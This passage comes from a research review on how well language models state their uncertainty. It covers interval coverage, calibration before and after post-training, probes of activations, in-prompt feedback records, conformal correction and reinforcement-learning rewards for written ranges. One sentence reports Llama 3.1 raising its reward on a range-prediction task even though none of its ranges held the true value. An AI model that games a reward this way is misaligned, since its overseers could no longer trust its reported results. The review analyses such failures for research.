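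Renda and colleagues found that asking for five quantiles instead of parameters, changing the system prompt, or varying the reasoning effort made little difference to models' intervals. People, by contrast, give noticeably better intervals when they state each bound separately or assign probabilities to a set of ranges.

Models give intervals that are too narrow even when they can work out the uncertainty from data. In *CausalDS* (2026), AI agents used datasets to estimate the effect of one variable on another, with a 95% interval. Statistical software can compute such an interval, but all 12 models' intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Coverage was 79% on clean data and 29% where the variables were most poorly measured. Most misses came from intervals that were centred about right but too narrow, while 27% came from estimates in the wrong place. On clean data, all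 15 misses were of the narrow kind, so the agents estimated the effect well but understated their uncertainty.

### When the range is fixed

In LifeEval, Michael and colleagues' test about ages at death, the model gives the probability that the true age falls within a fixed range around its guess. The models were far too confident when the range was one year either side, but not confident enough when it was 20 years. If we assume that ages at death follow a bell curve, each probability implies a standard deviation, which the table gives as a rough guide.

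| Margin | Average stated probability | Correct probability | Spread implied by the models | Spread implied by the life tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | about 3 years | about 12 years |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | about 16 years | about 12 years |

No single bell curve could produce both of the models' averages. Taken literally, the answers imply near certainty about the age at death when the margin is small and too much doubt when it is large. More likely, the models give a fairly high probability for any question and adjust it too little for difficulty. Michael and colleagues point out that people's confidence follows the same pattern.

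Models differ widely in how much they adjust their confidence to a question's difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence adjusts perfectly and 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored almost exactly 1, with an average confidence of 80% on questions where its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was within half a percentage point of the correct figure.

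The reasoning models may have been helped by seeing the life tables, which are public, in training. Even so, they did far better here than any model did at giving ranges in QuantSightBench. Models tended to be underconfident when they judged a fixed range that had about a 90% chance of containing the answer, but when they had to supply a 90% range themselves, they made it too narrow. The question format may not be the only reason, because the models and subjects also differ. People's overconfidence also depends on the format.

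### Models and people on the same questions

QuantSightBench, FermiEval and OpenEstimate had no human participants, so they can't show whether models are more or less overprecise than people. In other studies, people's 90% ranges typically contain the truth 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 62% to 79% for models in QuantSightBench. But most of the people were answering trivia from memory, while the models could search the news, sometimes for answers that were already known.

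*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in their answers with that of five models, using yes-or-no questions that required reasoning from facts. People were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 percentage points (o1) to 60 (GPT-3.5), although GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people.

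People and models differed most when they were unsure. People who said they were certain were right only 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. But when people put their chances of being right at 50%, they were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points for every 10-point drop in confidence.

Newer models may have narrowed the gap. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a human tester had the lowest expected calibration error, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had errors of only about 0.07. These low errors are weak evidence that the models' intervals are reliable, since Opus 4.6's 90% intervals contained just 74% of outcomes in QuantSightBench.

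Sun and colleagues also found that seeing a model's answer made people about 6 or 7 points more accurate, but raised their confidence even more. When people also saw the model's stated confidence, their accuracy did not improve significantly further, and their overconfidence grew from about 4 points to nearly 12.

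## Whether models hold more doubt than their intervals state

A model that gives too narrow a range may represent its uncertainty correctly but report it badly, or it may not represent that uncertainty at all. Suppose it gives 110 to 120 million ounces as its 90% interval for the silver deficit, while some distribution inside the network puts 90% of the probability between 80 and 160 million. Feedback then only has to teach the model to report the wider range, a skill that could carry over to any subject. If the internal distribution is as narrow as the stated range, feedback has to teach the model where its knowledge is unreliable, and what it learns about silver may not help with inflation. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants had at least some of the doubt that their ranges left out, since they expected many of their own 90% ranges to miss.

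Researchers have looked for a distribution wider than the stated interval in the spread of repeated answers, the probabilities of answer tokens, and the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

### Asking the same question many times

A base model has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. If it answers a question 50 times and 35 of the answers amount to "Paris", one can read that as 70% confidence in Paris. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence this way on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models, even the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

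Their explanation applies the result of Błasiok and colleagues to pretraining, which uses the log score. If a model's most common answer makes up 70% of its samples but is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from such answers would lower the loss, and this improvement is simple enough that training should find it. But the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. It usually can't when it reasons step by step through a mathematics problem, and it was poorly calibrated in that setting.

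Base models therefore have usable uncertainty about short factual answers without any special training. But the method can't detect every error. As *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) points out, samples from the same weights share any systematic mistake. If the training text kept repeating a wrong figure for the silver deficit, 50 answers might cluster tightly around it.

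Most people use models that have also had post-training, in which developers train a base model on example conversations, human preferences and rewards for good answers. Post-training tends to make a model's repeated answers more alike. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78% of cases. When they asked for A 70% and B 30% of the time, it always answered A. In each of three model families they compared, the post-trained version matched the requested distributions less well than its base model. In a fourth family, OLMo 2, the mismatch grew with every stage of post-training.

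GPT-4o could still describe distributions that it couldn't sample from. When it estimated how Americans had answered survey questions, it put about 22% of the probability in the wrong place, compared with 46% when it played one respondent at a time. But those distributions describe disagreement among people. A model could be quite sure that Americans split 60–40 on a question, so describing the split well doesn't show that it can describe its own doubt.

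Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* by asking models to summarise all the answers they might give. The summaries generally matched the models' sampled answers no better than a single answer did, unless the model first saw a set of its own samples. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen 2.5 (72B) often overstated its doubt. On 36% of questions, its summary offered several possibilities although its sampled answers all agreed.

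Kirchhof and colleagues call those summaries underconfident because they judge them against the samples. If post-training has made the samples too uniform, some of the extra possibilities in the summaries may reflect real doubt. The spread of the samples also depends on how researchers collect them. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 (70B) named the same airport 300 times out of 300 at a temperature of 0.2. That setting exaggerates a model's preferences, so a model that favours one answer by 70 to 30 gives it almost 99% of the time. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also found that the wording of the prompt affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of the base model.

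### Intervals from token probabilities

Token probabilities show what else a model might have written, without repeated sampling. Using them is laborious for a number like 117.6, because its probability is the product of several token probabilities, and every alternative number needs the same calculation. FermiEval's answers are powers of ten, so the exponent is usually a single token whose probability can be read directly.

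Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to reply with only an integer exponent and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%, then selected exponents, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reached 90%. The interval ran from the smallest selected exponent to the largest.

| Requested level | Coverage, stated | Coverage, from tokens | Interval score, stated | Interval score, from tokens |
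|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The token intervals came much closer to the requested coverage, but at the 90% level they had the worse score. They must have been much wider, or missed by a large margin when they missed. The method itself may be partly responsible. If the exponents 11, 12 and 13 have 88% of the probability and the next most probable is 30, the 90% interval runs from 11 to 30, which adds 17 points of width for little extra probability. The extra width improves the score at higher levels because the penalty for a miss is larger there, ten times as large at 99% as at 90%.

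The prompt for GPT-4o mini's stated intervals allowed some brief reasoning first, while the integer-only format allowed none, so comparing the two doesn't establish that the model had doubts it left out of its stated intervals. A person would also be less sure how many pennies cover Pennsylvania before working it out. Epstein and colleagues argue in an appendix that following a single line of reasoning makes a model too certain, and that averaging over several lines would correct this. They may be right, but good reasoning also reduces uncertainty, so a narrower distribution afterwards isn't necessarily a mistake.

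It is also somewhat unclear where the extra width came from. Epstein and colleagues say they adjusted the token probabilities to get the best interval score on 500 training questions, but they also say the method needs no calibration data. If the figures in the table include that adjustment, some of the width came from feedback on true answers. Even at face value, the token probabilities were overconfident, with 90% coverage at the 99% level, so a model that learned to report them perfectly would still underestimate its own errors.

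### What post-training does to confidence

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. It measures the probability each model assigns to each option's letter and, separately, the percentage confidence the model states for each option when asked. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the six models.

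| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained model in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the option letters | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Stated percentages | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Post-training made both measures less reliable, although accuracy rose. Most of the change in letter probabilities appeared even without the chat format. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found an even larger change on factual questions, where the ECE of Mistral Nemo (12B) rose from 0.017 to 0.264. Base models usually gave their wrong answers low probabilities, while post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability above 95%.

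The base models' stated percentages were already poor, so post-training can't be the only reason that models report doubt badly. These models come closest to having good internal doubts but failing to report them. Part of the gap between their internal and stated doubts comes from the format, however, because four separately stated percentages can add up to more than 100%, unlike the probabilities a model assigns to four answer letters.

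Some kinds of post-training harm calibration less than others. Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, uses the log score, while training on human preferences generally doesn't use a proper rule. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the supervised version stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version with added preference training was clearly overconfident. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning lowered a model's ECE to 0.034. These results fit the theory, although Jang and colleagues found that supervised training also made models worse at sampling from a requested distribution.

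It is unclear whether a post-trained model's token probabilities or its stated confidence deserve more trust. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reached opposite conclusions and shows that which of the two comes out better can depend on how calibration is measured, even when the answers are identical.

### Predicting the spread from activations

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tested whether a model's activations reveal how widely its answers would vary. They gave Llama 2 (7B) a series of numbers as text and had it write the next number 100 times. They then used the pinball loss to train a probe, a small separate network, to predict the quantiles of those 100 numbers. The probe's only input was the activations at the end of the series, before the model wrote any digits.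 It first predicted the order of magnitude and then the value on that scale.

| Training data for the probe | Test data | Share of the model's samples inside the probe's 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | New artificial series | about 91% |
| Real series | Other series from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Real series | Datasets left out of training | 82.1% |
| Artificial series | Real series | 67.7% |

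These percentages measure how many of the model's own samples fell inside the interval, not how many true values did, so they aren't ordinary coverage. If the samples were too close together, even a perfect probe's 90% intervals would contain far fewer than 90% of the true values. Piskorz and colleagues compared the probe with the true next values only for single best predictions, where it was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples.

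The samples come from the same network, so it had to contain information about their spread in some form. The experiment shows that a small network can extract this information before the answer begins, which makes it more plausible that training could teach a model to turn it into bounds. However, the fall to 67.7% shows that a rule learned on one kind of series can recover the spread much less well on another. Llama 2 also had each series' fluctuations in its input, which it wouldn't have when recalling a single fact.

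A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, checked for this by changing the activations. Gemma 3 (27B) answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. The researchers copied the activations at the line break after a confident answer to the same place after an unconfident one. This raised the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same, and the opposite swap lowered it. At some other positions, a probe could read the model's confidence but changing the activations had no effect.

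Gemma's ratings depended on an assessment of each answer that the network made before it reached the request for a rating. This is evidence against the view in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) that a model's stated confidence only imitates how people express confidence. The ratings were also not simply a readout of token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the activations after the answer. A similar experiment on intervals would change the activations that encode spread and test whether the written bounds move apart.

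### Extra trust in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. The researchers placed the same answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, the six open models gave estimates about 18 percentage points higher when the answer was in their own turn. For GPT-5.2, the estimates were 11 points higher.

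Greater confidence in answers shown as the model's own can't be justified by its reasons for choosing them, because the researchers put all four options in the model's turn, including the wrong ones. Depending on how they asked, confidence in the four options added up to between about 200% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's. Attributing the answers to the user reduced the overconfidence, but the totals still exceeded 100%. The bias also appeared on questions without answer options.

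The experiment did not include intervals, but it suggests an easy check. A researcher could take a model's 90% interval for the silver deficit, present it in a new conversation as someone else's forecast, and ask the model how likely the interval is to contain the true value. If the answer were typically 60%, the model's intervals would be omitting doubt that appears in its other answers, as happened with Teigen and Jørgensen's participants. The researcher would still need to check the 60% against outcomes.

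### Whether "belief" is the right word

Epstein and colleagues treat a model's belief as a probability distribution that should stay the same from one run to the next. If it varies, they want the model to report the average over runs. Without that requirement, any narrow range could be called honest because the belief was narrow in the run that produced it. On this definition, an honest interval has to allow for the other answers the model might have given.

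Repeated sampling is an imperfect measure of such a belief because it shows what a model tends to write, which can differ from how sure it is. Someone who always gives their best guess will repeat the same number even when they are very unsure of it. Post-training may push models towards the same habit, so uniform answers don't prove certainty. A wide spread is better evidence of doubt, unless it only reflects a high temperature or an ambiguous question. Token probabilities have the same weakness, since they also describe what the model is likely to write.

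A probe shows only that activations contain information about the spread of answers. Changing the activations, as Kumaran and colleagues did, can show that the model uses that information when it states its confidence. Such use is closer to what people mean by belief, but it doesn't show that the same information guides the model's other answers.

*The MASK Benchmark* requires that consistency of a belief, but models often lack it in their uncertainty. The same model can give one level of confidence in its token probabilities, another in words, and a third when the answer appears to come from somebody else. "Belief" is a reasonable word for a model's settled view that Paris is the capital of France, but "internal signals of doubt" is a safer term for its uncertainty about a quantity, because several signals may disagree.

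Feedback can work even if a model has no single belief about a quantity, as long as some signal rises when its errors are likely to be larger and training can link that signal to interval width. Base models have such signals for short answers, and FermiEval gives weaker evidence of them for quantities. But the signals are imperfectly calibrated and miss mistakes that all of a model's answers share, so feedback has to teach a model more than how to report these signals.

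## Feedback that leaves the model's weights unchanged

The easiest way to give a model feedback is to put its record in the prompt. Before asking about the silver deficit, a researcher could list 20 of the model's earlier 90% ranges with the true values, and add that only 12 of the 20 contained the truth. No published experiment appears to have done this and then measured the coverage of new intervals. Bahaj and colleagues came closest when they showed GPT-4o mini three of its own ranges without the true values, and it did worse afterwards. Researchers who did reveal outcomes have asked models for the probability that an answer is right, rather than for an interval.

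Intervals would be harder to correct this way than stated confidence levels. A model that says it is 90% confident but is right 60% of the time can copy the 60% from its record, but a record of 12 hits in 20 doesn't directly give the right interval width. If errors follow a bell curve, raising coverage from 60% to 90% requires intervals almost twice as wide, which the model would have to work out. The record is also noisy, since a forecaster whose long-run coverage is 75% will get 12 or fewer hits in 20 about one time in ten.

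An experiment like this would need to check coverage as well as width, because widening intervals on the wrong questions does little good. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), which studies forecasts of experimental results, fuller context made 80% intervals about 21% wider, but they contained the outcome only 49% of the time, compared with 51% for a shorter description. In another part of the study, the average width of intervals for accuracy rose from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, while coverage rose only from 59% to 61%.

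### A run of successes and failures

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a faulty one. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt, along with a warning that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, which means a calibrated model's estimates would average 50%.

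Every model's average was still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became somewhat less confident, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers. Its profits rose because it took fewer risks, not because it had become better at telling which tasks it could solve. Similarly, trained people in several experiments just became less sure of everything.

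This feedback was fairly weak. A model saw at most eight results, and only for contracts it had accepted, so a model that had become too cautious couldn't find that out. Barkan and colleagues had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Still, an older test had a similar result. According to *GPT-4's assessment of its performance in a USMLE-based case study* (2024), GPT-4's average confidence on medical exam questions did not differ significantly with and without feedback.

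### Fifty scored questions in the prompt

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *REHEARSE*, gave models a longer and more explicit record. A model first answers 50 four-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and states a confidence, c, between 25% and 99% for each answer. The score is

- 30 × log₂(4c) for a right answer
- 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3) for a wrong one

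A confidence of 25%, the chance that a pure guess is right, scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. This is a version of the log score, so reporting honest confidence gives the highest expected score.

The record of the whole game then goes into the prompt before each new question. Every entry gives the model's answer, its confidence, the correct answer and the score, followed by running totals and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." The prompt includes an instruction to study this record and adjust. The new questions come from three other tests: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), TriviaQA (factual trivia) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Fang and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step, and tested the record and the reasoning separately. The table gives averages over four models and the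 three tests.

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

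The expected calibration error fell by 58% with both additions, and reasoning alone accounts for about four-fifths of that drop. Reasoning reduced the error largely by making the answers more accurate. On the mathematics problems, Gemma 3 (27B) was right 30% of the time without reasoning and 95% of the time with it, and its calibration error fell from 0.689 to 0.035. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence must have been about 99% in both cases, so the error fell because its accuracy rose.

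The record had a smaller effect, lowering the error by 0.032 without reasoning and 0.036 with it. It lowered the error in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was gpt-oss-20B on mathematics without reasoning, where the model was already well calibrated and the record raised its error from 0.011 to 0.049. The record slightly improved discrimination when models answered directly and slightly reduced it when they reasoned.

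All this looks like a general drop in confidence. The models could hardly have learned more than that from the record, because it leaves out the text of the questions. A model can see that it was wrong at 80% confidence, but not what the question was about. The length of the record also made little difference. In the four combinations of model and test where Fang and colleagues varied the number of rounds, the average error was about 0.18 with 10 or 50 rounds and 0.20 with 100. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees likewise made almost all their progress from the first round of feedback.

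The choice of score hardly mattered either. Fang and colleagues tried a "symmetric" score that adds c − 25% for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. This score isn't proper, though they call it that. Anyone more than 50% sure does best by claiming 99%, so a model that tried to maximise the score would become more overconfident. Yet the average calibration error was only 0.011 higher than with the log score, so the models were evidently not working out which confidence would earn the highest score. They may have been reacting to the running averages and the verdicts, which were the same under both scores. An easy way to check would be to leave out the verdicts.

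### Practice without the answers

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, found that experience could make models more overconfident. In one of their five studies, people and models guessed what 25 quick sketches were meant to show. They saw the right answers for the first five, as practice. They then predicted how many of the other 20 they would get right, guessed those 20 without seeing the answers, and estimated how many they had got right.

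| | Correct, out of 20 | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

On average, each person's estimate of their score was off by 2.9 sketches before the game and 2.4 after it. ChatGPT's average error rose from 1.5 to 3.7. Cash and colleagues suggest that people could draw on their experience of the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models lack such cues.

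The contrast with REHEARSE has a simpler explanation. REHEARSE's record lists every mistake, whereas nothing in this conversation showed the models that a guess was wrong. Their confidence rose over the 20 sketches for which they had no feedback, and by the end the conversation contained 20 of their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give more credit to answers that appear to be theirs, which could push the estimates up.

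Missing feedback probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. Gemini had seen the answers to the five practice sketches. At its later success rate, it had about an 80% chance of getting all five wrong, yet it predicted ten hits in the next 20. Barkan and colleagues' models also remained overconfident although they saw the result of every contract they accepted. True answers may therefore have little effect unless the prompt also totals the results and compares the total with the model's confidence, as REHEARSE's record does. The two experiments also used different models and asked different questions, and a model's estimate of its total score needn't match its confidence in each answer. Running the drawing game with no answers, with answers only, and with answers plus running totals would settle this.

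Overconfidence grew in only some models. Cash and colleagues ran two trivia studies with the same structure, each with three practice questions. Gemini's overestimate of its score grew in both, by about 1.7 questions out of 22 and 2.5 out of 30, while ChatGPT's barely changed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's shrank in both, from 1.6 questions to 0.5 in the first study and from 3.9 to 3.4 in the second. Practice alone may therefore help some models, though Haiku's improvement was small.

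### Letting a program count

In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a program and the model both use a record of the model's past tasks to estimate its chance of success on a new one. The record stores each task with the model's stated confidence, the result, and a short lesson the model wrote after learning the result. The program finds the 50 most similar tasks on which the model was about as confident as it is now, and computes how often the model succeeded. If the model says 90% but succeeded on 30 of those 50 tasks, the program's estimate is 60%. The model then reads some of the same cases, looks for a recurring mistake and states a new confidence. The final figure is the average of the two estimates.

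On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the method cut calibration error from 0.256 to 0.055 for Qwen3.5 (397B) and from 0.314 to 0.085 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The record includes the tasks themselves, unlike REHEARSE's, and discrimination also improved, from 0.666 to 0.734 for Qwen. But half of the final figure is a count made by a program without the model, so these results can't be credited to the model's learning from its record. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on smaller versions of Qwen, the program's count remained almost as good down to 4 billion parameters, while the model's own rereading got worse below 27 billion.

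They also tested records with unreliable grades. Grades from a separate model, which matched the true grades 91% of the time, preserved most of the benefit. When the model graded its own work, the record was worse than one with no grades, because the model marked its confident mistakes as successes. This supports the simpler interpretation of the drawing game, where the models had only their own assessments of their guesses to use as feedback.

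### Conformal correction, step by step

A program can correct intervals on its own. Split conformal correction measures how far past intervals missed and widens new ones accordingly. Suppose a model has given ranges for nine past commodity deficits, in millions of ounces. Three ranges missed the true value, by 4, 10 and 25. The other six contained it, at distances of 5, 8, 12, 15, 22 and 30 from the nearer bound.

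1. Give each past range a score, which is the distance by which it missed. If the range contained the true value, the score is minus the distance to the nearer bound.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest: −30, −22, −15, −12, −8, −5, 4, 10, 25.
3. Add one to the number of past questions, multiply by the target coverage and round up. For a 90% target, 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the margin is the ninth score, 25.
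4. Move both bounds of the new range outward by the margin. A range of 100 to 130 becomes 75 to 155.

With an 80% target, the margin is the eighth score, 10, and the range becomes 90 to 140. With a 50% target, the margin is the fifth score, −8, and the range shrinks to 108 to 122. The method can therefore narrow ranges that are too wide as well as widen those that are too narrow.

It works for the same reason that a few remembered cities give predictable coverage. If the new question is like the nine past ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It has a one in ten chance of being the highest. Otherwise, the new range misses by no more than 25, so the widened range contains the truth. The method assumes that the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, which is a serious limitation when the subject changes, but it assumes nothing about how the model produced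 its ranges or about the shape of its errors.

Higher targets need more data. For a 99% target, step 3 gives 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so only an infinite range can guarantee 99% coverage. A finite margin requires at least 99 past questions. With exactly 99, step 3 gives 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the margin is again the largest past miss.

The 90% is also an average over all the records one might have collected. A record of only nine past questions may happen to contain no bad miss. About 13% of nine-question records give a margin so small that fewer than 80% of later ranges will contain the truth. With 500 past questions, long-run coverage will almost always be within three points of the target.

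### What the correction did for FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues applied this method to the ranges that three models gave for rough estimation problems. They describe the corrected coverage as nearly perfect for every model, including at the 99% level, where the original ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. The table gives the interval score before and after correction (lower is better).

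| Model | 90% level | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.0 → 21.6 | 63.7 → 43.6 | 321.9 → 122.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.9 → 20.8 | 55.6 → 42.7 | 237.6 → 109.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 28.9 → 23.3 | 59.3 → 42.6 | 318.6 → 125.3 |
| Reduction in the average | 25% | 28% | 59% |

The 54% reduction reported in the paper's abstract matches only GPT-4o mini's result at the 99% level. The gain is largest at that level because the models hardly widened their ranges when asked for 99% intervals, even though the score penalizes misses far more heavily there. For GPT-4o mini, the correction also scored better at every level than the intervals built from token probabilities, so a record of past errors was more useful than the model's internal signals of doubt, at least as Epstein and colleagues extracted them.

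Despite their better scores, the corrected ranges may contain little information at the 99% level. Scores are measured in powers of ten, so a forecaster whose ranges always contained the answer but spanned 109 powers of ten would score 109. The vast majority of FermiEval's answers lie between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁴⁰, a span of 60. Someone who ignored the questions and always gave that range might do about as well as the models at the 99% level, depending on how far outside it the remaining answers lie. At the 90% level, the corrected scores are between 20 and 24, so the models' ranges clearly contain some information.

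Newer models could use the correction too, since none of those that Qin and Andriushchenko tested reached its target.

### Why training should have to beat it

The correction doesn't change the model, which would give the same narrow range if asked again. A sorting procedure and a few hundred past outcomes could raise coverage from 60% to 90%, so the same rise in a trained model is by itself no evidence that the model has learned where its knowledge is weak.

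Training can improve ranges further by making them wider on questions where errors tend to be larger and narrower on the rest. In the earlier example, errors have a standard deviation of 5 on half the questions and 20 on the other half. Suppose a model can tell the two kinds of question apart but makes all its 90% ranges half as wide as they should be. The table shows two ways to correct the ranges, with the expected interval score for each averaged over both kinds of question.

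| Ranges | Easy questions | Hard questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model gives them | ±4.1 (59% coverage) | ±16.4 (59%) | 79 |
| With the same margin added to all | ±13.7 (99%) | ±26.0 (81%) | 58 |
| With every width doubled | ±8.2 (90%) | ±32.9 (90%) | 52 |

Adding a fixed margin, as Epstein and colleagues did on the scale of powers of ten, gives 90% coverage overall but makes the easy ranges too wide and leaves the hard ones too narrow. Doubling the widths is ideal here, and it needs no training either. The program divides each past miss by the width of its range before sorting them, then multiplies the margin by the width of the new range. It could also calculate the margin from similar past questions, as Zhang and colleagues' program does for confidence. Researchers should therefore compare a training method with a well-designed correction, not just the simplest one.

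No such correction can help if the model's ranges don't reflect how hard each question is and similar past questions don't reveal it. Training might still help if the model learns to use an internal signal of doubt that its written ranges had left out, or to make better central estimates. Researchers could test this by using the same past outcomes for training and for the correction, then also correcting the trained model's ranges with outcomes not used for either. If the trained model still has the better interval score, its ranges have become more informative. Comparing the errors of the midpoints would show how much of the improvement comes from better central estimates.

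REHEARSE lacks this comparison. Fang and colleagues left out statistical rescaling because it needs questions with known answers, but their game supplies 50. In the sample record they print, Llama 3.1 (8B) has an average confidence of 83% and an accuracy of 65%. Subtracting that 18-point difference from every later confidence would have cut the model's calibration error on MMLU-Pro from 0.57 to roughly 0.39, assuming it was always overconfident by more than 18 points. With the record in the prompt and no reasoning, the error was 0.48, so the model seems to have used only part of the information in the record.

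Improving the model itself would still be useful, because it may act on its own forecasts. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions to accept contracts were roughly sensible given their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high, which made the decisions worse. An agent that plans around its own forecast of the silver deficit will likewise act on a range that is too narrow, unless the program corrects the range first.

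## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on numerical outcomes

The most direct way to train honest intervals would be to have a language model write 90% intervals for several thousand questions, score each one with the interval score, and use reinforcement learning to make the better-scoring ones more probable. No published study appears to have done this, or to have applied the pinball loss to quantiles that a language model writes in its answer. *FinBench* (2026) uses the interval score to test language models' 80% intervals for financial returns, and *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses it as one of six terms in a reward for a model that reads tables of numbers, not text. The closest language-model studies either reward written ranges with a different score or train something other than a written range.

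### Rewards for written ranges

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how much more of a resource, often tokens, an AI agent would need to finish a task. Partway through the task, the model gives a lower and an upper bound for the remaining amount or declares the task impossible. A range that misses the true amount scores zero. A range that contains it scores 1 minus the ratio of its width to the true amount, so if the agent needs 1,000 more tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8.

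The main experiment used Qwen2.5 (7B) and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. Before training, 10.5% of the model's ranges contained the true cost. The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning, which required them to choose the width of the target ranges themselves.

| Width of the target ranges | Coverage after fine-tuning | Error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the remaining cost | 26% | 45% |
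| 100 tokens | 47% | 49% |
| 1,000 tokens | over 90% | 170% |

A model trained on such targets learns to copy a width, so its coverage depends largely on the width the researchers picked. If every target is 100 tokens wide, the training doesn't teach the model to give a wider range when it is less sure.

After reinforcement learning, coverage was 47% and the median error of the midpoint was 28%. Fine-tuning on 100-token ranges had already produced 47% coverage, so the reward seems mainly to have improved the midpoints. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning failed. The model either called every task impossible or wrote answers in an invalid format.

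Lin and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the reasoning ability to give precise intervals. Another possible explanation is the score, which has no nominal coverage level and, like the payments in Dargnies and Hollard's training game, is maximised by lower coverage when a forecaster is less sure. For a bell-curve belief with a standard deviation of half the remaining cost, the highest-scoring range has only 37% coverage. This figure treats the true cost in the score as equal to the forecaster's central estimate. A model with a standard deviation of a little over a third of the remaining cost would maximise its score with 47% coverage.

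The researchers trained with a combined reward to prevent collapse, so that can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 (8B) raised its reward on Sokoban from 0.006 to 0.155 although none of its ranges contained the true cost, so a model could evidently earn this reward without good intervals. Qwen2.5 did better on other tasks. Its ranges contained the true value 57% of the time for the cost of answering search questions and 79% of the time for spending in a simulated warehouse.

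Liu, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *REC-RL*, trained models to count the objects in a picture that fit a description, such as "green pears on the table". The model first writes a range, as a step towards a single count. The range earns a reward only if it contains the true count, and the reward is larger the closer both bounds are to that count. The smaller model's average counting error on test images fell from 5.62 to 5.48 with a small weight on this reward, but rose to 5.68 with a weight five times as large.

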